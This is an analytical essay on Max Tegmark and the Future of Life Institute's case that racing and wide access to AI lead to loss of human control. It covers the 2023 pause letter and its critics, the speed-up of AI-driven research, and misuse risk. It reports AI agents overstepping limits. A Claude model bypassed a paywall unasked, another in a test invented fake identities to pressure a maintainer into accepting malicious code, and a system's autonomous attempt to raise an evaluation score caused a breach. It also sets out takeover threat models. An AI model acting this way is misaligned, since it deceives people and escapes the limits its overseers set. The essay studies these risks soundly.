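# Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute on the spread of powerful AI and the loss of human control

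## The March 2023 letter asking for a pause

Max Tegmark is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation founded in 2014 that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded FLI (Fortune, 2023). In 2017 FLI held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced one of the earliest sets of principles for governing AI. FLI told the British prime minister that by 2023 it had become a leading voice on AI policy in Washington and Brussels. Tegmark was then its president, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was its executive director.

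FLI's funding from the Musk Foundation became an issue in 2023. The foundation had given it about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left it on bad terms and then signed FLI's letter, so some readers saw the letter as an attempt to hold back a competitor. Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

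Tegmark and FLI worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do most intellectual tasks that people can, including developing AI itself. Superintelligence is general intelligence far above the human level. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems whose actions matter to them. A capable system can cause this without malice if it is misaligned, which means it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. The problem is more pressing with agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, because their errors are actions rather than just wrong answers. At the extreme, loss of control is an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

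The claim examined here is Tegmark and FLI's view that loss of control is likely if developers keep racing, powerful AI spreads to a great many users, and there are no binding limits. In such a race, each developer puts speed before safety for fear that a rival will arrive first. Binding limits are legally enforceable restrictions on building or releasing AI, as opposed to voluntary promises. Tegmark and FLI do not predict that loss of control will happen, because they think people can still change these conditions.

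Racing and proliferation are separate premises. Three companies could race while keeping their models secret. Proliferation, the spread of a capability to many actors, happens through leaks, theft, falling costs or the publication of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter. A critic might also accept both premises but reject the conclusion, arguing that developers will slow down voluntarily when the danger is plain enough. The March 2023 letter tested that argument by asking developers to pause.

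### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. FLI wrote that AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It called on all laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, FLI said governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would ensure any system that followed them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

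That phrase comes from criminal law and sets a very high standard of proof. It also shifts the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a system is safe before building it, whereas the usual practice is to wait for someone to show harm. FLI claims in a footnote that there is ample legal precedent, but its example is a much weaker principle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which requires only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". The letter includes no test for whether a system has met either standard.

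The letter asked for a pause only on training models more powerful than GPT-4, a narrower request than the headlines suggested. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), FLI explained that it did not want to ban AI research and development in general or withdraw products already on sale. Only a handful of companies could train a model beyond GPT-4. FLI considered compute, the processing used to train a model, a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, though it named no figure. As a precedent, it cited the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference, also at Asilomar, had drawn up safety rules.

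Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments with seven recommendations. FLI wanted mandatory third-party audits, controls on access to compute, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against model leaks, more public money for safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. Two of these, the proposals on compute and leaks, bear on proliferation. In the letter, FLI had only briefly called for tracking model leaks and large pools of compute; in the paper, it explained how governments might do so.

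FLI focused on compute because governments can find and count it. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months, and their supply chain is highly centralised, whereas talent, data and algorithms are hard to track. FLI therefore proposed that nobody should get access to large amounts of compute without first completing a risk assessment. Governments would monitor data centres, and the chips' firmware would alert regulators to an unauthorised large training run. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to check who their customers were, because Chinese firms had sidestepped American export controls by renting processing power.

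These measures govern who can make a frontier model, but a finished model is a file that can be copied. In early March 2023 somebody leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant for approved users only. Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, an issue of FLI's newsletter, noted that people with some technical skill could now run it on their own computers, and warned that once everybody has powerful AI in their pocket, somebody will do harm with it. FLI proposed a compulsory watermark, an identifying mark hidden in the model's parameters or in its trained response to certain inputs, so that a developer could trace a leaked copy and sue the leaker. A watermark may deter a leaker who fears being caught, but it cannot retrieve copies that have already leaked. FLI proposed nothing specific for developers who publish a model's parameters on purpose, although its call for certification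 before deployment might have covered them.

### The objections

The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and its page showed 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly nine in ten came in the first six weeks. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most eminent AI researchers, whom FLI had consulted on the text. Communications of the ACM noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Alphabet did not sign.

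Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first reference is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They argued in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* that AI's harms already exist and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems, and that regulators should address transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't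 have".

Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and FLI added in its FAQ that it had supported laws against present harms, including the European Union's AI Act. On hype, FLI conceded that it might be wrong about AGI but thought the consequences would be too large to ignore if it was right.

The claim in this objection that FLI exaggerated where the technology was going is now hard to maintain. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies declared that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Such people have a motive to talk up their products, but they were asking for the means to slow AI development. The complaint about neglected harms concerns priorities, so advances in capability cannot answer it. The letter contains nothing on bias or the treatment of workers, though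 FLI named discrimination and bias among the harms of AI in the FAQ it published on 31 March.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of superintelligence for two decades, made the opposite criticism. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign the letter because he thought FLI was understating the danger and "asking for too little to solve it". He argued that humanity would get no second attempt, because other engineers can learn from failures but a failure here would leave nobody to learn. FLI accepted part of this, writing in the policy paper that governments might not complete its recommendations within six months, but that a pause would at least "hold the moving target still" while they began. This answers Yudkowsky only if the pause can be extended. The letter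 asks for a pause of "at least" six months but does not specify who would extend it or on what grounds.

Others doubted that anybody could carry out a pause. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who signed the letter on the first day, told Shani Murray that he shared this doubt. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* makes the argument more fully. It says that language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, that the cost was dropping fast, and that the know-how was already widespread. A compressed model based on LLaMA, in the same class as OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, ran on an ordinary laptop. The article calls containing such models "a non-starter" and argues that governments would do better to regulate applications under product safety rules.

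These critics were talking about a model that already ran on a laptop and could not be recalled, while FLI wanted to stop models that did not yet exist and would need a data centre. But a capability that required a leading laboratory in 2020 was available on a consumer machine three years later. Limits on the largest training runs could therefore postpone wide access to a given capability but probably could not prevent it.

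The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that a ceiling set at GPT-4 restricted OpenAI and gave everyone else time to catch up. FLI replied that six months was too short for catching up, and that nobody wins by developing an uncontrollable system. FLI's own policy paper weakens this reply. It estimates that OpenAI used about 700% more compute for GPT-4 than was used for the next closest model, so competitors could have increased their training runs about eightfold without exceeding the ceiling. They might not have managed that in six months, but the pause would still have restricted OpenAI much more than its competitors.

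### No pause, and a delay of six weeks

The laboratories kept training larger models, and no government imposed a moratorium. FLI had foreseen the reason in its FAQ, where it supposed that the companies would like to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI companies, described the same pressure on companies and countries, and added that the world still lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

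Individual companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused its own model training after an AI system's autonomous attempt to raise its score on a cybersecurity evaluation led to a security breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic slowed down without such an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

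The delay differed from the pause requested in 2023 in more than scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely. The delay covered one company and one training run. It was public, but readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how an outsider could distinguish it from an ordinary gap between training runs.

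Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspected that the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's staff keep improving their methods with the help of existing models, and the run that begins in January can presumably use what they have learned. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and the same modelling found a larger effect for this measure. If the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly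 all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for legislation, the median delays rise to about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated similar delays to superintelligence, 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stressed how uncertain the numbers are. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who had signed the 2023 letter, compared the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

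The estimate of two to three days is awkward for FLI as well as for Anthropic. FLI had also asked for a halt to large training runs while other research continued, and had presented this as a virtue. The estimate does not apply directly to 2023, when AI did little of the research and a six-month pause by every laboratory would have been a much larger intervention. Still, it suggests that a pause on training alone delays progress by less than the length of the pause, and that the delay shrinks as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. A pause can also serve other purposes. FLI wanted the months for writing protocols and building institutions, and if Anthropic spends its six weeks making its model harder to steal, that would be useful even if the pause did little to slow progress.

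It is not certain that competition punishes a company that pauses alone. According to a report on a possible pause mechanism, summarised by Fudan University, such a company falls behind technically and commercially without making anyone safer. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading proves little, and six weeks is a modest sacrifice, but investors did not treat restraint as a disaster. The small size of the voluntary steps so far is stronger evidence on this question. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic had said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving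 itself. Critics aren't convinced*. These are very nearly the terms of the 2023 letter, and no company can meet them alone.

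## Tegmark's April 2023 essay in Time

A month after the letter, Tegmark explained its reasoning to general readers. *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) compared the world's response to superintelligence with *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 Netflix satire in which astronomers find an object on course to wipe out humanity. Their workable plan to deflect it loses out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and political expediency. The filmmakers had climate change in mind, but Tegmark thought the film worked even better as a parody of the reaction to AI. Later in 2023, he told TIME that it was still an excellent picture of where the world was heading.

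### The argument

Most of the essay consists of replies to thirteen responses that Tegmark considers foolish. The argument behind the replies runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is information processing, and it does not matter whether carbon or silicon does the processing.
2. Machines can therefore in principle do any intellectual task, including AI development, and many companies are trying to build AGI that does.
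3. Somebody will set AGI to design better AI, which will design better AI in turn, until the result is superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal will try to preserve itself and gather resources. If its goals differ from ours, it will displace people as a side effect.
5. Nobody has a trustworthy plan for aligning or controlling such a system, and AI is growing more powerful faster than the relevant know-how and regulation are improving.
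6. So people are likely to lose control, and perhaps to die out, unless they slow down.

The third premise comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Tegmark grants that people have always used one generation of technology to build the next, but he argues that the process now needs fewer and fewer people, so the time for each doubling could fall from years to weeks or hours. He does not assume that the AI doing this will be a larger language model. He argues that Einstein's brain outperformed GPT-4 at physics while using only 12 watts and far less data, so better designs must exist, and AGI could look for them.

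Tegmark supports the fourth premise with the example of the West African black rhinoceros. People drove it to extinction because they were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horns, not because they hated it. The habitat is a better example than the horns, since poachers killed rhinos on purpose. He also answers the objection that AI cannot be conscious or have goals by arguing that neither thought would comfort somebody fleeing a heat-seeking missile.

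The first two premises look stronger than they did in 2023, when Tegmark challenged sceptics to name tasks that AI would never do. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The fifth premise has held up too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still writes of "our uncertainties about alignment" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But the danger arises only if superintelligence arrives before a method of controlling it. Tegmark expects this order because developers are racing each other, which is why he asks for more time.

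The responses he mocks fall into four main groups. Some people deny the danger because they think machines cannot match the brain, progress will stall at AGI, or a superintelligence would be kind. Others consider it too distant to worry about, as the computer scientist Andrew Ng did in 2016 when he likened worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A third group calls the subject a distraction from present harms, as critics of the letter had, and Tegmark replies that no other risk will matter if humanity is extinct. Fatalists hold that humanity deserves its end, that AI is the natural next stage of life, or that nobody can stop it. He replies that not trying is the surest way to fail and that there is still time to change course. He also rejects the objection that China would win if America paused.

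At the time, Harrison Dupré found Tegmark's answer to the deniers unconvincing in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, since many experts thought AGI was far off or would never come. Among the evidence he cited was a Microsoft paper reporting "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, which Harrison Dupré thought read like marketing.

### The survey and the asteroid

Tegmark opens with the statistic that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. It comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded, so the statistic refers to about half of those respondents.

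The wording also matters. One question asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median answer for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", was 5%. About 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero. Another question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only 149 people answered it, and their median was also 5%. When AI Impacts asked a different group about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10%. A disaster with one specified cause cannot be more probable than the same disaster from any cause, so the difference comes from wording or from chance.

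Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 15% of those invited responded, 2,778 people in all, and the medians were very similar. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, which puts Tegmark's "half" at the top of the range. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds of fully automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gain resources. The least worried experts tended to know least about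 such concepts. Learning the argument may make people worry, or worried people may just be more likely to read about it.

These surveys show that fear of extinction is not a fringe opinion among AI researchers, but they do not establish that the chance of extinction is 10%, or 5%.

The asteroid comparison is weakest here because astronomers can measure an asteroid's path, and their estimates converge as they observe it for longer. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, and within a week further tracking had brought it close to zero. Nobody can track superintelligence this way. Estimates of its risk depend on an argument and on expert opinion, and another thousand survey responses would not settle the matter. In one respect, though, the comparison understates Tegmark's case, because AI, unlike an asteroid, is being built by companies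 that could stop.

Mathias Sundin made a related objection in Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* in March 2024. He argued that being able to imagine a disaster is no reason to think it will happen. This is a fair criticism of the survey, whose respondents had little to go on but imagination. It is less fair to Tegmark's argument, which describes a mechanism that can be partly checked. If he and Good are right, AI should take over a growing share of AI research, and the research should speed up. Sundin's objection is stronger against the fourth premise, which is harder to test before it is too late.

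### Four broken precautions

Tegmark also lists four things that, according to conventional wisdom, developers of powerful AI should not do: teach it to code, connect it to the internet, offer a public API (an interface that lets outside programs use the model) or start an arms race. He argues that the industry has broken all four rules and so proved that it cannot regulate itself. His conclusion goes a little far, since the companies had never agreed to the rules. Still, his reasons for each rule are sensible, and developers have since moved further from the first three.

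Coding was on the list because it makes self-improvement easier. Anthropic has reported that its Mythos model led its staff to merge eight times as much code, although lines of code are a poor measure of research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from Anthropic staff that the company's internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

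Models also now work on the internet as agents, and this causes trouble that resembles, on a small scale, what Tegmark feared. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude bypassed a paywall, unasked, to get vote counts from the state of Georgia. In a British government test, another Claude model invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The testers said they had found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to reports on both cases.

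Leading companies do not follow the rule against public APIs and routinely sell such access. Open-weight models can be used without an API, so malicious users can build on either kind of model.

The arms race continues, but its participants have begun to discuss limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published data on the company's training progress, even though this helps competitors, because he considered shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also hopes for common limits, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). So far these are proposals that neither company has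 to follow.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Pachocki's data have become important evidence on Good's argument. They concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text; a later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for doing tasks well. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to measure the first stage with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words, notes the probability *p* that it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average over all *N* words, or more precisely word fragments, of a test text is the pretraining loss:

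loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, so a lower loss is better.

OpenAI released this figure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

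This is relevant to the part of Good's argument that predicts faster progress, but it doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research and spare computing power all at once. That would produce the same bend in the curve.

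Loss also doesn't track everything people mean by capability. *Don't Worry About the Vase* observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved greatly through later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Conversely, Techkoll reports that two broad capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

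Better evidence about the cause comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They measured capability with a version of one of those indexes. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The race limits what the public can learn about its danger, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's estimate.

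There are two good challenges to the 80% figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company also had more computing power for experiments, and that counting it brings AI's share below half, which would still be a large contribution. The more damaging challenge is nostalgebraist's, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's doubling came a year later and looks much the same, so it may have come from the same advance. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of Anthropic's speed-up, and its reasons for crediting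 AI with what followed are redacted.

Even if METR is right, Good's intelligence explosion still requires AI to do the research without people, and METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. The explosion also requires each speed-up to lead to another, which a single doubling of the pace does not show. Cotra explains why even maintaining a doubled pace is difficult. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, AI's contribution must also keep growing to maintain that pace.

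Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, states the condition for an explosion as a ratio, *r*:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms roughly doubles the research that the chips can do. If *r* is above 1, that extra research more than doubles efficiency again, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is below 1, each round produces a smaller gain than the last, and the explosion fades. Nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate *r* well. Past figures for *r* may also be too high, because some algorithms help only in larger training runs, and the runs could not grow much with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson expects that correction to be small.

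In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that METR's findings made him much more inclined to expect full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, which he thinks "could go either way". Computing power for experiments may still become the bottleneck. Even without an explosion, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that society could handle that. Tegmark's case for more time could therefore hold without the explosion Good described, although his prospect of doublings in weeks or hours depends on it.

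## The June 2023 Munk Debate and the argument from wide access

Tegmark's essay in Time dealt mostly with AI that escapes its makers' control. Two months later, at a public debate in Toronto, he also argued that AI that obeys its owner perfectly could be deadly if anyone could have it. This argument is a reason to fear proliferation in particular, and it does not depend on an intelligence explosion lasting weeks or hours.

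The Munk Debates are a Canadian series held twice a year. The motion on 22 June 2023 was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Tegmark spoke for it with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed FLI's letter. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies AI and complex systems (and is not the Margaret Mitchell who criticised the letter). The event sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

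Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Accounts of the final vote differ. Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) reports that the recording showed 61% to 39%, while 3M Health Information Systems' *AI talk* gives 60% to 40%. The organisers' result page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. A reader of von Wendt's post copied a tally of 64% to 36% from the organisers, which is consistent with that swing.

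The win means little, because the vote measured only how persuasive some ticket buyers found the speakers. The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, provisionally called the result a draw, and the organisers emailed ballots to ticket holders. Von Wendt notes that nobody knows how many replied. If 500 did, a swing of three points could easily be chance. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing cannot show this, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

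The motion was also too easy to defend. Tegmark told the audience, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" (*Munk Debate on AI*, 2025). Asteroids also pose a risk above zero, and LeCun put the danger from AI at about that level. A pause needs a much stronger justification, though von Wendt records that Tegmark put the risk above 10%. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests that the four might instead have debated whether researchers should publish frontier models, the question to which Tegmark's argument about access leads.

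### Three routes to disaster

Tegmark began with the growing "blast radius" of technology. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, he went from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons and argued that the damage people can do grows exponentially. LeCun had proposed to make AI safe by refining it step by step, but Tegmark, like Yudkowsky, doubted that people could safely learn from their mistakes with anything as powerful as superhuman AI.

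He then described three routes to disaster, which he had also set out in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news outlet, before the debate. One is misaligned AI, which his essay had illustrated with the black rhinoceros. Mitchell called it a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than people that lacks the common sense to understand what they want. But two days later, Bengio pointed out in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that understanding a wish is different from acting on it. LeCun objected that the desire to dominate evolved in social species, so engineers can simply leave it out. That doesn't answer the argument in Tegmark's essay that an AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

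Mitchell had a stronger argument about the evidence available in 2023. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, and lied to the worker by claiming to be visually impaired. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had suggested using a worker and had typed everything in, and that GPT-4 could not access the web. That explanation does not cover later cases, such as the paywall that Claude bypassed without being asked.

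Another route is competition. Companies that keep human workers lose to companies that replace them with better and cheaper AI. The same pressure applies to chief executives, generals and governments, until people have handed over every important decision and the economy no longer needs them. Nobody has to attack anyone for this to happen. Tegmark found this route "remarkably little discussed", although he thought it the most obvious of the three routes. LeCun and Mitchell's side replied that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their ability to decide for themselves, and that companies which adopt AI may not always do better. The counter-argument was that people could turn to mental work when machines took over physical work, but superhuman AI would be better at both.

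Unlike malicious use, neither of these routes requires powerful AI to spread widely. One careless laboratory could release a misaligned system, and a few rival companies or states could lose control of AI by competing. Malicious use would remain a risk even if researchers solved alignment completely, so that AI always did what its owner wanted, because some owners would want to do harm. Tegmark's example was American mass shooters, who try to kill as many people as they can. He thought that many of them would tell a superintelligent AI to do the same if they had one. The AI would then be working as designed, and "it's the human being unaligned". Better alignment would not prevent this, and might make the AI a more dependable weapon.

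### How access multiplies the risk

Bengio made the same argument, based on the number of people who would have access. Once AI smarter than people is easily accessible, he told The Hub, it is "almost certain" that somebody will instruct it in ways that could lead to a major catastrophe. He included people who mean well but misunderstand the technology, so wide access also makes accidental misalignment more likely. In testimony to the US Senate a month later, Bengio (2023) listed four factors that governments could influence. The first was access, meaning who can tinker with powerful AI and under what rules.

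A short calculation makes the point clearer. Its figures are invented for illustration and come from none of the debaters. Suppose that *N* people have access to a dangerous system, that each has a chance *p* of trying to cause a catastrophe with it, and that a fraction *q* of attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*

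With *p* at one in 10,000 and *q* at one in 100, the results are as follows.

| People with access | At least one attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 100,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The people in the last row are no more dangerous than those in the first. With 10,000 people, defences that stop 99 attempts in 100 cut the risk from 63% to 1%, but a hundredfold increase in users raises it to 63% again. ChatGPT already had over 100 million users in 2023. If a dangerous system had that many users, defences would have to stop all but one attempt in a million to keep the risk at about 1%.

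Bengio gives a similar formula, built from four statements that all assume no relevant change in regulation. *A* is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. *B* is that somebody will then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal, and *C* is that somebody's instructions will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. *D* is that existing defences will nevertheless protect us. The risk is then roughly

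*P*(*A*) × [1 − (1 − *P*(*B*)) × (1 − *P*(*C*))] × (1 − *P*(*D*))

The middle term is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of bad instruction occurs. Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost the same factor. In the example, reducing access from 10,000 people to ten lowers the chance of an attempt by a factor of about 630, but reducing it from ten million people to 10,000 lowers that chance only from near certainty to 63%. A given restriction achieves less on its own when misuse is closer to certain at the outset, and Bengio thought misuse almost certain. Restrictions and defences work much better together. If defences also stop 99 attempts in 100, reducing access from ten million people to 10,000 lowers the chance that at least one attempt succeeds from near certainty to 1%.

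The calculation assumes that everybody is equally dangerous, which favours closed systems. In a statement to the US Senate, Bengio warned that controllable AI could still be dangerous in the hands of people who want economic, political or military dominance. Such people may be common among those who would run a closely guarded system. If ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is 65%, slightly higher than for 10,000 people at one in 10,000. This is a serious problem for any proposal that relies only on limiting the number of users. Bengio proposed placing the most powerful systems under international organisations, with a committee rather than one person deciding what to ask of them.

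Assuming that the attempts are independent, by contrast, favours Tegmark's argument. If every attacker relied on the same weakness, the attempts would succeed or fail together. If there were a 1% chance that the weakness existed, the risk would never exceed 1%, however many people tried. Real attackers would try different things, so the actual risk presumably lies between that 1% and the figure that independence gives.

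### Defenders, turbojets and society's complexity

LeCun did not deny that bad people would use AI, but he replied that good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" and will therefore have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social networks already rely on AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. On stage he conceded that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but saw no reason to think they always would.

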